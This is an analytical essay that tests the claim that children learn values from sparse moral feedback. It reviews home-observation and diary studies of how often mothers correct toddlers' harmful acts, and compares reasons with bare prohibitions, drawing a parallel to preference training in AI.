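# How Much Moral Feedback Children Receive, and How It Compares with AI Preference Training

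## The claim that children learn values from few signals

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act on the aims and values that people intend. Some alignment writers argue that values must be easy to learn, because children end up with roughly the values of the community that raises them after fairly little correction. They conclude that a capable AI system should need only a small amount of value training.

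The middle step of that argument is the sparse-signal premise that children acquire moral values from few signals. This is a claim about quantity, so researchers could in principle check it by counting signals, mainly moral feedback. Moral feedback is any reaction to a child's own act that marks the act as right or wrong toward other people. A father who says "don't bite your sister" gives moral feedback, as does a playmate who walks off after a shove or a grandmother who thanks the child for sharing a biscuit.

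Language models receive training signals in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Preference training comes later and adjusts the model toward responses that people, or another model, prefer. Its usual unit is the preference comparison, a single judgment that one of two responses is better. Lang and Forré (2025) write in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that alignment work often relies on such human feedback to teach AI systems human preferences and values. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and preference training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has for example trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss its written principles and the reasons for them.

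### Who makes the argument

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose come closest to stating the premise outright in their essay *AI is easy to control*, published in late 2023 on their website, AI Optimists. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, which Steven Byrnes (2023) thought much too low in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope was already known as a critic of pessimistic forecasts. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that he won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy that September for an essay against the idea that AI will suddenly grow in power and leave human values behind.

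In *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Belrose argue that human values must be simple because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them. They contrast values with science and technology, which can grow more and more complex because people divide the labour and no one person has to know it all. Since each member of a society has to hold its values, they write, "values must remain simple enough to be learned by children within a few years." They then argue that if human values are easy to learn and to use in making decisions, an AI system will have learned them well before it becomes capable enough to destroy a civilization.

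Pope and Belrose also conclude that AI developers have an easier job than parents. Parents routinely instill values in their children, although they can reach a child's brain only through what the child sees, hears and feels, whereas developers can adjust a neural network directly. Critics dispute the comparison between parents and developers.

The quoted sentence gives a length of time but not the number of signals. A few years of waking life could include a handful of corrections a week or several an hour, and the sentence would be true either way. To conclude that children receive few signals, a reader must also assume that those years contain little moral feedback.

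Pope has elsewhere argued something closer to the premise. He thinks the human brain and current AI systems work on similar principles, in that both build a model of the world mostly by prediction and need only a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) to direct what they have learned. This is a claim about proportions, and a small share of everything a child takes in might still be a large number of events.

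AI researcher Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) responds to a common worry that as AI systems improve, their abilities will carry over to new situations but their good values will not. Millidge expects values to carry over further than abilities, mainly because judging is easier than doing. In preference training, the reward model, which scores responses, is often a small addition to a much larger system, yet it works well. Checking a proof also takes less effort than finding one. A judge who is unsure can assume the worst and will usually do fine, while an agent who is unsure still has to explore and choose what to do.

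He then turns to young children, who know what they want and notice when things go wrong, even in new situations, but are much worse at bringing about what they want. The ability to assess a situation therefore comes before the ability to change it. However, this example concerns the child's own wishes. A toddler who knows that she wants the red cup has not shown that she knows it is wrong to snatch it.

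Millidge does not say that children need few corrections either. He argues instead that a learner picks up values as part of a general model of the world, and that "there is ample data to learn them from (humans love to discuss values!)". He also admits that he does not fully understand how the human reward system instils values. At least one commenter has quoted his passage on ample data to support a further claim, which his post does not make, that developers could manage with less value data if the system learned very efficiently from each example.

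Cognitive scientists who build computer models of moral learning also start from sparse evidence, but their evidence is the child's limited observation of how a few people make moral decisions, and it need not include correction. So people who say that children learn values "from little" may mean either that children receive few corrections or that they observe few moral decisions.

### Feedback, explanation and exposure

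Children get three kinds of evidence about values. Feedback is a reaction to something the child did. Explanation gives a reason why an act is right or wrong, whether or not the child has just done it. Exposure is seeing or hearing how other people behave and what happens to them as a result, and a child can learn from it without being corrected.

Suppose two-year-old Sam hits his baby sister with a wooden spoon because she took his cup, and his mother says "No!" This is scalar moral feedback, which grades the act without giving a reason. Sam has to work out whether he was wrong to hit, to hit a baby, to use the spoon, or to make noise.

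Now suppose she says, "No! That hurt her. Look, she's crying." Psychologists use the word induction for discipline that gives reasons, especially by pointing out how the act affected someone else. Her explanation reduces the number of lessons Sam could draw. If the act was wrong because it hurt the baby, then the spoon hardly matters, and pinching her would also be wrong, even though nobody has told Sam so.

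If the mother then picks up the baby, rubs her arm and talks to her softly, Sam also sees how an adult treats somebody who is hurt, even though the mother is doing it for the baby and not to teach him. Within perhaps ten seconds he has had feedback, explanation and exposure. If the mother had slapped Sam's hand instead, he would still have had exposure, but to an adult hitting someone out of anger.

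Any of these can also occur without the others. Sam's five-year-old brother, Leo, watches from the doorway. He gets no feedback because he did nothing, but he sees a blow, a reprimand and some comforting. The next evening, the mother reads Sam a story about a bear who hits his friend, and she talks about why the friend went home. Sam gets an explanation that isn't about anything he did.

Some versions of the scene are hard to classify. If the mother is in another room, the baby's howl is the only reaction Sam gets. The howl follows his act and shows that it hurt. But babies also howl when someone takes a cup away from them, and Sam, at two, may not be able to tell the difference. A researcher has to make a rule for such cases and apply it consistently.

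The count also depends on the unit. An observer who counts discipline encounters (episodes in which an adult tries to change what a child is doing against the child's wishes) would record one for the whole scene with Sam. An observer who counts each remark could record three, and one who counts only reasons would record one or none, depending on what the mother said. None of them would record anything for Leo, so a sparse-signal argument based on counts of discipline encounters leaves out whatever he learned in the doorway.

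### Four kinds of transgression

Parents also correct children for many things that wrong nobody. Developmental psychologists sort misbehavior with a scheme that owes much to Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana. In the version most useful for counting, a moral transgression harms or wrongs someone else, as when a child hits someone or grabs their toy. A prudential transgression puts the child herself in danger, as when she runs toward the road. A pragmatic transgression causes mess or inconvenience, such as milk on the carpet. A conventional transgression breaks a custom, as when a child eats soup with her fingers or calls a teacher by first name where other pupils do not.

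Turiel separated morality from convention by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the rule against it were removed. Pupils could call teachers by their first names if the school allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong because it hurts someone.

Mothers of very young children have several of these kinds of rules. In *Mothers' Conceptions of Everyday Rules for Young Toddlers*, Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang (2000) asked 106 mothers to rate their rules, and how well their children complied with them, when the children were 14 months old and again at 24 months. The rules mostly concerned safety, the protection of property, and behaviour toward other people, with rules about conventions added as the children got older. Mothers gave moral reasons for rules about other people, prudential reasons for rules about safety and property, and conventional or psychological reasons for rules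 about conventions.

Compliance rose with age and was higher for safety, property and behaviour toward others than for other matters. All of this comes from the mothers' own ratings, so it is evidence of which rules they held and how they justified them, but not of how often they enforced a rule on an ordinary day.

Property rules are hard to classify. The mothers defended them with the same type of reason as safety rules, whereas a researcher with a pragmatic category might well file a broken vase under mess and inconvenience. An owner fond of the vase might say that the child had wronged her. The categories classify reasons as much as acts, and throwing a wooden block is a different transgression depending on whether it flies toward a window or a baby.

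Counting how often a child hears "no" does not measure how much moral feedback the child receives. Suppose a mother says "no" to her toddler ten times in an hour. Three keep him off the stairs, two protect a bookshelf, one is about shoes on the sofa, and two stop him from hitting or grabbing. Another refuses him a second biscuit, and the last answers his question about whether Grandma is coming today. The first eight are part of discipline encounters because they try to change what he is doing, but only the two about hitting or grabbing are moral feedback.

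Counting the word "no" also misses moral feedback given in other ways. In the same hour the mother might say "gentle" when he reaches for the baby's face, frown at him across the room after a shove, and thank him for handing over a toy. Together with the two moral uses of "no", that makes five pieces of moral feedback. A researcher who searched a transcript for "no" would report ten, including eight that aren't moral feedback, and would miss the three that don't use the word.

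Sorting the feedback by the rule at stake corrects the first error. Correcting the second requires an observer who records praise, gestures and facial expressions as well as prohibitions, because a transcript of the mother's speech would leave out her frown.

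## How often parents correct young children

*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) reports that during 72 visits to American homes, mothers stepped in 1,861 times to stop or criticise something a toddler was doing, or 10.3 times an hour. Dahl sorted these interventions by the kind of rule at stake, and only 120 of them (6.4 percent) concerned harm to others, or about 0.67 an hour.

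The other fifteen in every sixteen were about something else, mostly mess and danger.

### Dahl's home visits

Dahl recruited 26 families from a database of parents in the western United States who had expressed interest in taking part in research. An observer spent two and a half hours in each home when the child was about 14 months old, and most families had further visits at 19 and 24 months. Four families had dropped out by the last round, and the visits totaled 180 hours.

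Every visit included a mealtime, with the mother and an older sibling under eight present. Dahl asked the mothers to act as they would without a visitor. The observer kept at a distance, filmed the toddler, and made an entry on an iPod Touch whenever the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or judged an act negatively.

It is often unclear from film why a mother stepped in. If she steers a toddler away from a cabinet, she may be thinking of the bleach inside it or of the good plates. So the observer reviewed the footage and phoned the mother about the unclear cases (typically 30 to 40 percent). Research assistants who did not know Dahl's hypotheses then sorted the situations into moral harm (such as hitting, biting or kicking), prudential and pragmatic. If a mother was worried about both mess and harm to someone, they classed the situation as moral. Two coders independently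 categorized a fifth of the visits and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Each entry covers a whole situation, no matter how many things the mother said or did. In the longest one, she acted 27 times.

Pragmatic situations were the most common, at 1,042 (56.0 percent), followed by prudential ones at 699 (37.6 percent). In the 120 harm situations, the toddler's target was a sibling 43 percent of the time, a parent 40 percent and a pet 17 percent. Without the pets, the rate of harm situations falls to about 0.55 an hour.

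Mothers also varied widely in how often they corrected harm. The mothers of five of the 26 infants never corrected them for hurting somebody during the visits, and three of those five infants had all three visits, which came to seven and a half hours of observation.

The rate of 0.67 an hour is probably too low as a count of moral feedback. Dahl left out a remainder of about 6 percent of all situations, half of which were conflicts over property. Working back from his totals, that is roughly 60 situations, or half as many as he counted for harm. A toddler who grabs her brother's truck has wronged him, even if she hasn't hurt him. If all 60 count as moral, mothers gave moral corrections about once an hour. Some probably don't, since a mother who says "that's mommy's cup" may only want to protect the cup.

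Observers logged only attempts to stop the child and negative judgments, so the count excludes, for example, a mother thanking her child for sharing a biscuit. It also excludes anything a father or sibling said. Observers may have missed some events, because Dahl considered them ready once they logged 80 percent of the events that the main observer logged.

Mothers gave a reason in 41 percent of situations, with no reliable difference between the three kinds of situation. If that share holds for harm, about 49 of the 120 corrections came with a reason. In 63 percent of the harm situations with a reason, the mother mentioned harm to the other person, as in "That'll hurt your sister." That makes about 31 such remarks, the clearest cases of induction in the data, in 180 hours, or about one every six hours.

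### How mothers marked harm as different

Dahl was mainly interested in how firmly mothers correct toddlers, not how often. He wanted to know whether they insist more when a toddler hurts someone than when the toddler climbs on the sofa or tips out a drawer. If they do, toddlers could begin to tell moral rules from other rules before they understand much speech.

On average, mothers insisted harder when the issue was harm. Of their commands about harm, 90 percent were direct, such as "Don't hit your brother", compared with 76 percent for prudential matters and 73 percent for pragmatic ones. They tried to distract the child in 4 percent of harm situations and 11 percent of the others. They compromised or gave in during 2.5 percent of harm situations (3 of 120), compared with 10.3 percent of pragmatic ones.

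The widest gap was in how often mothers offered comfort. When the toddler became upset, they softened the correction with a kind word or an offer of compromise in 41 percent of prudential and 51 percent of pragmatic situations, but in only 8 percent of harm situations.

Dahl checked whether the mothers were firmer about harm to others because the potential injuries were worse. Coders rated how badly someone could have been hurt if the child had carried on, and the prudential situations, where the child was in danger, were more serious on average (2.94 against 2.05 on a five-point scale). The extra firmness therefore had some other source. The mothers themselves rated stopping harm to others as slightly more important than keeping their child out of danger.

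This could help a learner with little data. The 1,741 corrections unrelated to harm still teach a child what an ordinary prohibition sounds like, so a firmer one might stand out.

Most of the single cues are weak, though. Harm situations are rare, and mothers use direct commands most of the time for everything. If a toddler knows nothing else about the situation, hearing one direct command raises the chance that it is about harm only from about 6 in 100 to about 8 in 100. This is a rough calculation from Dahl's percentages that treats each situation as containing one command. Physical intervention was more common for harm on average, but only 43 percent of mothers showed that pattern. A toddler would have to combine several cues, and Dahl thinks children probably do, drawing on the mother's insistence, her words, the victim's distress and their own experience of pain.

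The toddlers did respond differently. They stopped at once in 59 percent of harm situations, compared with 42 percent of prudential and 46 percent of pragmatic ones, and they protested least over harm. They may have noticed the difference in their mothers' reactions. A simpler possible explanation is that a toddler who has just hit someone has less reason to continue than one halfway to an open cupboard.

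### Harmful acts and the mothers' response

A low rate of correction could mean that toddlers rarely hurt anyone, or that they often do and mothers let much of it pass. For his doctoral thesis, Dahl counted how often infants harmed others without provocation, which helps to tell these explanations apart. The rate was 0.85 acts an hour at 14 months, 1.42 at 19 months and 1.27 at 24 months.

Weighted by the number of visits at each age, the average is about 1.17 harmful acts an hour, or about 210 acts in 180 hours. Mothers stepped in over harm in 120 situations. A naive comparison suggests that they left more than 40 percent of the harmful acts uncorrected.

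However, the 210 acts counted in the thesis were all unprovoked, while mothers also stepped in when a toddler hit back. Some of the 120 corrections must therefore have been for acts outside the 210, so the share of unprovoked acts that went uncorrected is higher than it looks.

The timing of mothers' interventions supports the same conclusion. The toddler had completed a harmful act before the mother first intervened in only a third of the harm situations. In the rest, she intervened during the act, for example by catching a raised hand. So about 40 corrections in 180 hours followed a completed act. If the thesis counts only blows that landed, mothers responded to far fewer than half of them.

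The choice of what to count has the opposite effect. A toddler who hits his brother four times and then hears "Stop hitting" has committed four acts and received one correction, but it would be odd to call three of those hits uncorrected.

Some of the acts were probably also accidents. Dahl separates apparently deliberate acts from "miscalibrated force", where any harm was accidental, according to a summary of his research on unprovoked force in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. He avoids the word "aggression" because it implies an intent to harm, which is very hard to judge in an infant. A mother whose toddler pats the baby too hard may just move his hand, or do nothing.

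These problems don't cancel out neatly, so 40 percent is not a measured rate of neglect. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile unless mothers did not respond to a good number of harmful acts. Many of those acts may have been minor or out of the mother's sight. The victim may well have reacted, but Dahl's log of maternal interventions would not show it.

Moral feedback is sparse in the sense that parents correct only some of a toddler's harmful acts. He also has to interpret the times when he pushed his sister and nobody corrected him, and he could reasonably conclude that pushing is sometimes fine.

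### Commands and discipline encounters

Other researchers have found quite different numbers. Bailey (1977), in *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, watched 15 mothers at home with firstborn children of about 14 months. She visited each pair six times for 40 minutes and analysed the last four visits. On average, a mother gave one command every two minutes, or 30 an hour.

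Most of these were instructions to do something, such as "Give me the ball" to a child playing with blocks. Bailey counted prohibitions separately. The average mother issued six an hour, and they made up 3 percent of what mothers said to their children. Bailey did not sort prohibitions by the rule at stake, so her thesis does not show how many were about hurting someone. She regarded compliance at this age as neither moral nor immoral, though many theorists she discusses saw it as a precursor to moral development.

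The mothers in Bailey's study ranged from about one prohibition an hour to about 17. Each mother was fairly consistent from one visit to the next, so these differences don't just reflect good and bad days. With only 15 mothers, the average could easily have come out higher or lower.

Martin Hoffman, a psychologist at New York University, argues in *From Discipline to Internalization* (2000) that guilt and concern for others originate in discipline encounters, especially those in which a child has harmed someone. He defines an encounter as ending when the child complies, the parent gives up, or something like the doorbell interrupts them. In a study of preschoolers he published in 1963, the average encounter took two or three attempts by the parent (one took 17), and the children complied in over 80 percent of encounters.

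Hoffman's first reason for singling out discipline, rather than play, explanation or parental example, is that discipline encounters are frequent. Dahl's figures weaken this argument because most of these encounters are about mess or danger. Only a small share involve the child harming somebody, the kind Hoffman thinks matters most. He could reply that a child who learns to take a parent's disapproval seriously in a hundred disputes about cupboards will also take it seriously when the dispute is about biting. But the cupboard disputes would then be teaching the child to pay attention to parents, and not much about morality.

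The blog post *empathic education* (2011) reports that such disciplinary encounters occur every 6 to 9 minutes between the ages of two and ten. The post describes discipline almost exactly as Hoffman does, so the figure probably comes from his work. MDedge, a medical news site, reports a similar rate for misbehavior rather than discipline, with toddlers and preschoolers misbehaving every 6 to 8 minutes.

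One encounter every 6 to 9 minutes is plausible for toddlers. That is 6.7 to 10 an hour, just under Dahl's figure of 10.3. If 6.4 percent of these encounters concern harm, as in the homes Dahl studied, a child gets a moral correction about every 1.6 to 2.3 hours.

A 1971 study by Minton, Kagan and Levine is an early example of the kind of home study that could support such a rate, but it covered only one age. As Bailey describes it, they observed 90 children, all 27 months old, at home for five hours each. They recorded how often a child broke established household rules and whether the parents responded with physical punishment or an explanation. Counting broken rules doesn't measure how often parents intervene, since a parent can miss a violation or let it go, and many household rules have nothing to do with other people. A study of two-year-olds also cannot establish how often parents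 discipline an eight-year-old.

### Why the counts differ

The table puts the hourly rates side by side. The last two rows count what children did, and the others count what mothers did.

| Source | Children | What counts as one | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey | 15 firstborns, about 14 months | Any command | 30 |
| Dahl | 26 toddlers with an older sibling, 14 to 24 months | Situation in which the mother stops or criticises the child | 10.3 |
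| Bailey | Same 15 firstborns | Command not to do something | 6 |
| Dahl | Same 26 toddlers | Situation in which the mother steps in over harm to others | 0.67 |
| Dahl's doctoral thesis | Infants at 14, 19 and 24 months | Unprovoked harmful act | 0.85, 1.42, 1.27 |
| Hay and colleagues' pooled studies | 323 toddlers with other children | Hit or push | 1.6 |

Much of the gap between the rows comes from the studies' different units. If each of Dahl's situations took two or three attempts, as Hoffman's encounters did, the mothers in his study made 20 to 30 attempts an hour. That is close to Bailey's 30 commands, but the similarity is coincidental, because most of Bailey's commands asked the child to do something rather than to stop, and Dahl would not have counted many of them.

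The measured rate of commands depends on how "command" is defined. Bailey separated commands from what she called reflections, in which a mother tells a child to do what the child is already doing. If a toddler is dropping a ball into his mother's lap and she says "Give me the ball", she isn't trying to change his behaviour. Reflections were nearly as common as commands, so counting them together would have almost doubled the reported rate. Bailey criticised an earlier study for failing to make this distinction.

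Definitions of harm vary too. A commentary on Monograph Matters, a website of the Society for Research in Child Development, follows Dahl in defining forceful behaviour as abrupt force applied to another person's body, directly or with an object. It contrasts this with measures by Dale Hay and her colleagues, which sometimes require the child to be angry and sometimes include force toward someone's property, such as tugging on a toy.

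The monograph *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports results from five observational studies that Hay and colleagues pooled, covering 323 toddlers. Over 70 percent of the toddlers tugged on another child's toy at least once, at a mean rate of 3.3 times an hour. Half hit or pushed another child, at a mean rate of 1.6 times an hour. So a researcher who counts toy-tugging as a wrong will find about three times as many wrongs as one who counts only hitting and pushing.

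Mothers in Dahl's study, by contrast, stepped in over property only about half as often as over harm. This may reflect the setting rather than greater tolerance of toy-grabbing. A toddler among peers who have one attractive toy truck between them has more occasion to grab than a toddler at home with a bigger sibling.

The people and things in the home also affect the count. Dahl studied only families in which the child had an older sibling, and 43 percent of the harm corrections were about a sibling. Without those, the rate drops from 0.67 to about 0.38 an hour, although an only child might make up some of the difference by hitting a parent more.

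Bailey found that mothers gave more commands in homes where the child had less space, and more instructions to do things where more forbidden objects were within reach. Dahl similarly notes, about his own percentages, that an ordinary house contains many more objects to spill or climb than people to hit. Parents can use gates and locks to keep a child away from stairs and drawers, but not to prevent conflicts with a sibling.

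The hourly rate of harm corrections is therefore safer to apply to other families than the 6.4 percent share. A family that clears its shelves will correct the child less often about vases but just as often about biting, so the moral share will rise even though the child gets no more moral feedback. The mealtime in each of Dahl's visits probably lowered the share, since toddlers can be corrected for throwing food. Dahl suggests that a playground visit might raise it.

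The mothers in these home studies also knew that someone was watching. A mother might step in more readily in front of a visitor to avoid looking careless, or she might let things go to keep the peace. We can't tell from Dahl's or Bailey's figures which effect was stronger. Bailey used only the later visits, so her families had some time to get used to her, whereas Dahl's observers came back after five months.

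A small audio recorder that a child wears all day would be easier for a mother to forget and would cover many more hours, but, like a transcript, it would miss silent corrections. In Dahl's study, 18 percent of the mothers' individual actions in harm situations were physical, such as holding the child back. A recorder could miss even more with younger children. In *Caregivers’ Prohibition to Infants’ Transgression During a 10-minute Free Play*, a thesis from the University of California, Merced, caregivers in a laboratory playroom stopped 12- and 13-month-olds physically more than with words. A recording would also not show why a mother said "no". Even with video, Dahl's observers had to phone the mothers about a third of the time to ask why.

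### Children older than two

Dahl gives hourly rates for children up to 24 months old and Bailey up to about 14 months, while Minton, Kagan and Levine studied children only at 27 months. Hoffman's preschoolers were older, but he reports how long an encounter lasts and how it ends. None of these studies gives an hourly rate of moral correction for children over five, so any such rate is extrapolated from toddlers.

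There is reason to distrust it, because the corrections were already changing within the ten months that Dahl covered. Mothers used distraction in 17 percent of situations at the first visit and 7 percent at the last, and they also came to use physical intervention less. The toddlers protested out loud in 1 percent of situations at 14 months and 12 percent at 24 months. Mothers also rated all the rules as more important as the children got older.

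Harmful acts become less common too. According to Dahl, they increase in the first half of the second year and then decline over the following years, so corrections for hitting should eventually become rarer. Other wrongs may take their place, such as cheating at a board game or telling tales about a friend, which a seven-year-old can do but a 14-month-old cannot. Seven-year-olds also spend much of the day away from their parents, and the people who notice a broken promise or a stolen eraser during that time are mostly teachers and other children.

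## Correction with reasons and correction without

The mothers Dahl watched gave a reason in 41 percent of the situations he logged. An hourly rate counts a correction with a reason the same as a bare "no". If a reason teaches much more than a "no", a child could learn a lot from few corrections, and the rate would not measure how much guidance the child received.

### Hoffman's account of induction

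In his chapter on discipline, Hoffman writes that the test of moral learning is whether someone who is about to harm another person wants to avoid it, or at least feels guilty and tries to make up for it afterwards, even with no witnesses. Dahl notes that young children comply with about 60 percent of parental interventions, but a toddler who lets go of his sister's hair because his mother is standing over him has not met Hoffman's test.

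Hoffman thinks induction can get a child past that point, and in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), the book that contains the chapter, he gives the central role to guilt that grows out of empathy. In the example of Sam and the wooden spoon, his mother catches his arm, which stops him, and says, "That hurt her. Look, she's crying." Sam's attention shifts from the cup he wanted back to the baby, and her crying upsets him too. Hoffman calls this empathic distress, a bad feeling that comes from someone else's. His mother's words also connect the crying with the spoon, and once Sam sees himself as the cause, his distress becomes guilt.

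Sam then stores the guilt together with the rule. In *Implications for Socialization and Moral Education* (2000), a later chapter, Hoffman calls this an emotionally charged script that links harmful acts to distress and guilt. In time the script works without the inductions, so Sam feels bad when he raises his hand, even if his mother is out of the house and nobody has spoken.

The process can break down at any point. Sam may be too angry about the cup to look at the baby, or he may be upset by the crying but never connect it with the blow. Hoffman lists the abilities that turn simple distress into concern for another person, including telling oneself apart from others, using language, taking another's point of view and working out causes. Two-year-olds have these only in part. Dahl notes that children don't seem to robustly distinguish moral violations from others until around their third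 birthday, so the toddlers he observed, aged 14 to 24 months, may have been able to use only some of what their mothers told them.

Parents can also make a child stop through power assertion, which is discipline by force, threat or punishment. If Sam's mother slaps his hand, he thinks mostly about his own sore hand, and he may learn to hit the baby when she isn't looking. Another method is withdrawal of love, as when she turns away and says she doesn't want to be near him. This turns Sam's attention to keeping his mother close, which also has little to do with the baby. Both lessons depend on a parent finding out, but the baby cries whether or not a parent knows, so on Hoffman's account induction has a better chance of holding when there are no witnesses.

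Hoffman thinks parents need to apply some pressure, because with too little the child ignores the explanation, but too much makes the child too frightened or angry to take it in. Most real encounters mix the methods. He calls induction the discipline of choice for many educated middle-class Americans, but he also cites a 1995 Harris poll in which 80 percent of 1,250 adults said they had spanked their children. The pollsters didn't ask how often, so the figure doesn't separate parents who spanked once from those who did it every week.

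### Hearing the message and accepting it

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow thought that psychologists had put too much weight on the choice of discipline technique. In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (1994), they propose that a child takes on a value through discipline only if the child perceives the parent's message accurately and then accepts it.

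Perception or acceptance can fail even when the parent gives an excellent reason. If Sam's mother says "That hurt her" while pulling the spoon out of his hand, Sam may think the message is about the spoon. His brother Leo, who is five, is more likely to understand the message but not accept it. Suppose Leo shoves a friend who knocked over his tower, and his father explains that the friend banged his elbow. Leo understands this, but he thinks the friend deserved it and that his father would agree if he had been watching.

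Grusec and Goodnow expect children to accept a message more readily when the parent's reaction seems appropriate to what they did, when they want to go along with the parent, and when the value feels like their own idea. A fair parent's curt "no" could therefore teach more than a lecture from a parent the child thinks unjust. This is an objection to ranking induction above other methods without considering how the child sees the parent and the correction. Hoffman's account can explain part of this, since an angry child who doesn't attend to the victim won't come to feel guilty. It has more trouble explaining Leo, who attends to the victim and still thinks he was right.

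Parents give more moral feedback than children absorb. The mothers in Dahl's study made roughly 31 remarks about harm in 180 hours, so the toddlers could have absorbed at most about 31 such reasons from those corrections.

### What a reason adds to a "no"

The difference between a "no" and a reason can be put in terms of information. One bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A reaction that can only be yes or no therefore carries at most one bit on average, and less when the child can guess the answer in advance. If a mother objects to a fraction $p$ of a child's acts, the average information in whether she objects is

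$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when she objects to half of them and about 0.47 bits when she objects to one in ten.

Now put numbers on Sam's problem. His blow with the spoon had, let's say, eight features that could have made it wrong:

- it hurt the baby
- it involved touching the baby
- it was revenge for the cup
- it made a noise
- it involved a spoon
- it happened in the kitchen
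- it happened at lunch
- it interrupted his mother, who was talking

Suppose exactly one of these eight makes an act wrong, and Sam thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Identifying it takes three bits of information, because $\log_2 8 = 3$.

His mother's "No!" gives him none of the three. The act had all eight features, so the "no" could refer to any of them. Sam learns that he did something wrong, but not which feature made it wrong.

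To make progress with yes-or-no signals, Sam has to do something else and see what happens. Say he bangs the spoon on the table the next day, at lunch in the kitchen, while nobody is talking. That act has four of the eight features (noise, spoon, kitchen, lunch). If his mother lets it pass, and Sam can count on her to object to anything wrong, he can cross off those four. If she objects, he can cross off the others. Either way he has four left, and two more acts that each happen to halve what remains will bring him down to one. A toddler doesn't choose his acts to halve the possibilities, so in practice it would take him longer.

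Sam also can't count on his mother to object, since Dahl's figures suggest that mothers let many harmful acts pass. Suppose she never objects to a harmless act and objects to six in ten wrong ones. When she ignores the banging, the chance that one of those four features is what makes an act wrong falls from 50 percent to about 29 percent, and he can't rule any of them out. The banging now gives him about 0.4 bits of information on average, so he would need more than seven such acts on average, instead of three.

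Telling Sam "That hurt her" identifies the relevant feature and gives all three bits of information at once. It also applies to things Sam hasn't done yet, such as letting the gate swing shut on her fingers.

The reason doesn't cover eating her biscuit while she is asleep, however, which wrongs her without hurting her. Taken literally, it also rules out combing the knots out of her hair, because that hurts too. Sam also has to know already what "hurt" means. The three bits come partly from the sentence and partly from everything he has learned about words and people, and without that background he would learn nothing from the sentence.

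The size of the advantage also depends on the list of candidates. I treated them as equally likely to simplify the arithmetic, but a real two-year-old who has just heard his sister howl may already suspect that the howl matters more than the kitchen. The more strongly he suspects it, the less the reason adds. A preference comparison in AI training conveys at most one bit, like a "no", while a written principle can specify the feature that matters, as a reason does.

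### Tone of voice

Parents rarely say "no" in a flat voice, and their tone could give a child some of the information that a reason would. If Sam's mother used one tone only for wrongs against other people, hearing it would narrow the possible reasons for her "no" to three (hurting the baby, touching the baby, or revenge) before she explained anything.

In *Vocal Tones Influence Young Children's Responses to Prohibitions*, Dahl and Tran (2016) tested whether infants respond differently to the tones adults use about harm to others and about inconvenience. A voice in one of these tones told infants to stay away from a toy. Older infants complied more than younger ones when they heard the tone used about harm, but not when they heard the tone used about inconvenience.

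Infants seem to become sensitive to the tone adults use about harm. Avoiding a toy is an odd measure of moral understanding, though, because touching one hurts nobody. An infant could comply because a stern voice is alarming, without knowing that people use it when someone has been hurt.

Parents also use a sharp voice for other reasons. Vrijders and colleagues, who study how preschoolers respond to tone, point out that parents may speak forcefully when they are under pressure, such as when getting a child ready for school on time, or when they have asked several times for toys to be put away. A child who heard the same sharp tone about putting on shoes and about biting would learn less from it.

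### Evening reports from 220 mothers

If reasons do more than prohibitions, children who hear more reasons should behave better toward others. Essler and Paulus (2022), in *Caregivers' everyday moral reasoning predicts young children's aggressive, prosocial, and moral development*, looked for this pattern in ordinary family life. Because moral transgressions are rare, they sent 220 mothers of children aged 5 to 46 months a questionnaire at 7 p.m. on nine consecutive days, rather than sending observers into homes.

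Each evening the mother reported how many times her child had physically or psychologically harmed someone, or would have if she hadn't prevented it. She then described the most serious case, rated how strongly she had reacted in various ways, and wrote down what the child did next. The mothers described 884 cases. Of these, 69 percent involved physical harm, 15 percent emotional harm (such as name-calling), and 14 percent taking or destroying someone's things.

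The reports give a lower rate than the earlier counts. The mothers answered on about seven of the nine evenings and reported transgressions on four, about 2.2 each time. Over all the days they answered, at about ten waking hours a day with the child, that is about one transgression every eight hours. Dahl's mothers stepped in over harm more than five times as often. Some of the gap must come from memory, because by seven in the evening a mother has probably forgotten a shove at breakfast. Some comes from differences between the families. All of Dahl's toddlers had an older sibling they could hit, while 43 percent of these mothers had only one child, and a fifth of the children were under 13 months.

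Five months later, the mothers reported on their children's behavior toward others. Essler and Paulus tested whether this behavior was related to the mother's negative emotion, directive remarks and reasoning in the first round. Negative emotion did not reliably predict any of it. The table gives the coefficients for the other two, meaning the difference in the child's score associated with one extra point on the mother's five-point scale.

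| Child's behavior five months later | Mothers in the analysis | Reasoning | Directive remarks | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 65 | −0.33 (p = 0.032) | not significant | 10% |
| Comforting others | 60 | 0.39 (p = 0.006) | not significant | 28% |
| Sharing | 60 | 0.23 (p = 0.037) | 0.33 (p = 0.038) | 24% |
| Helping | 60 | not significant | not significant | 10% |
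| Defiance | 58 | not significant | not significant | 6% |

These effects are moderate. Based on the spread of scores that Essler and Paulus report, children whose mothers scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning scored roughly 0.4 standard deviations lower on aggression and nearly half a standard deviation higher on comforting.

I would put little weight on these results. Only 72 of the 220 mothers came back for the second round, and Essler and Paulus had calculated that they needed 103 to detect a medium effect reliably. They ran fifteen tests, and three of the four significant results have p-values between 0.03 and 0.04 and would not remain significant after correcting for that many tests.

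Age is a bigger problem. Mothers reasoned more with older children, by about 0.03 points per month, so the mother of a 40-month-old would score about 0.7 points higher than the mother of a 16-month-old. Older children are also better at comforting people. The regressions in the table include the mother's three kinds of reaction but not the child's age, so age differences could explain some or all of the link between reasoning and comforting.

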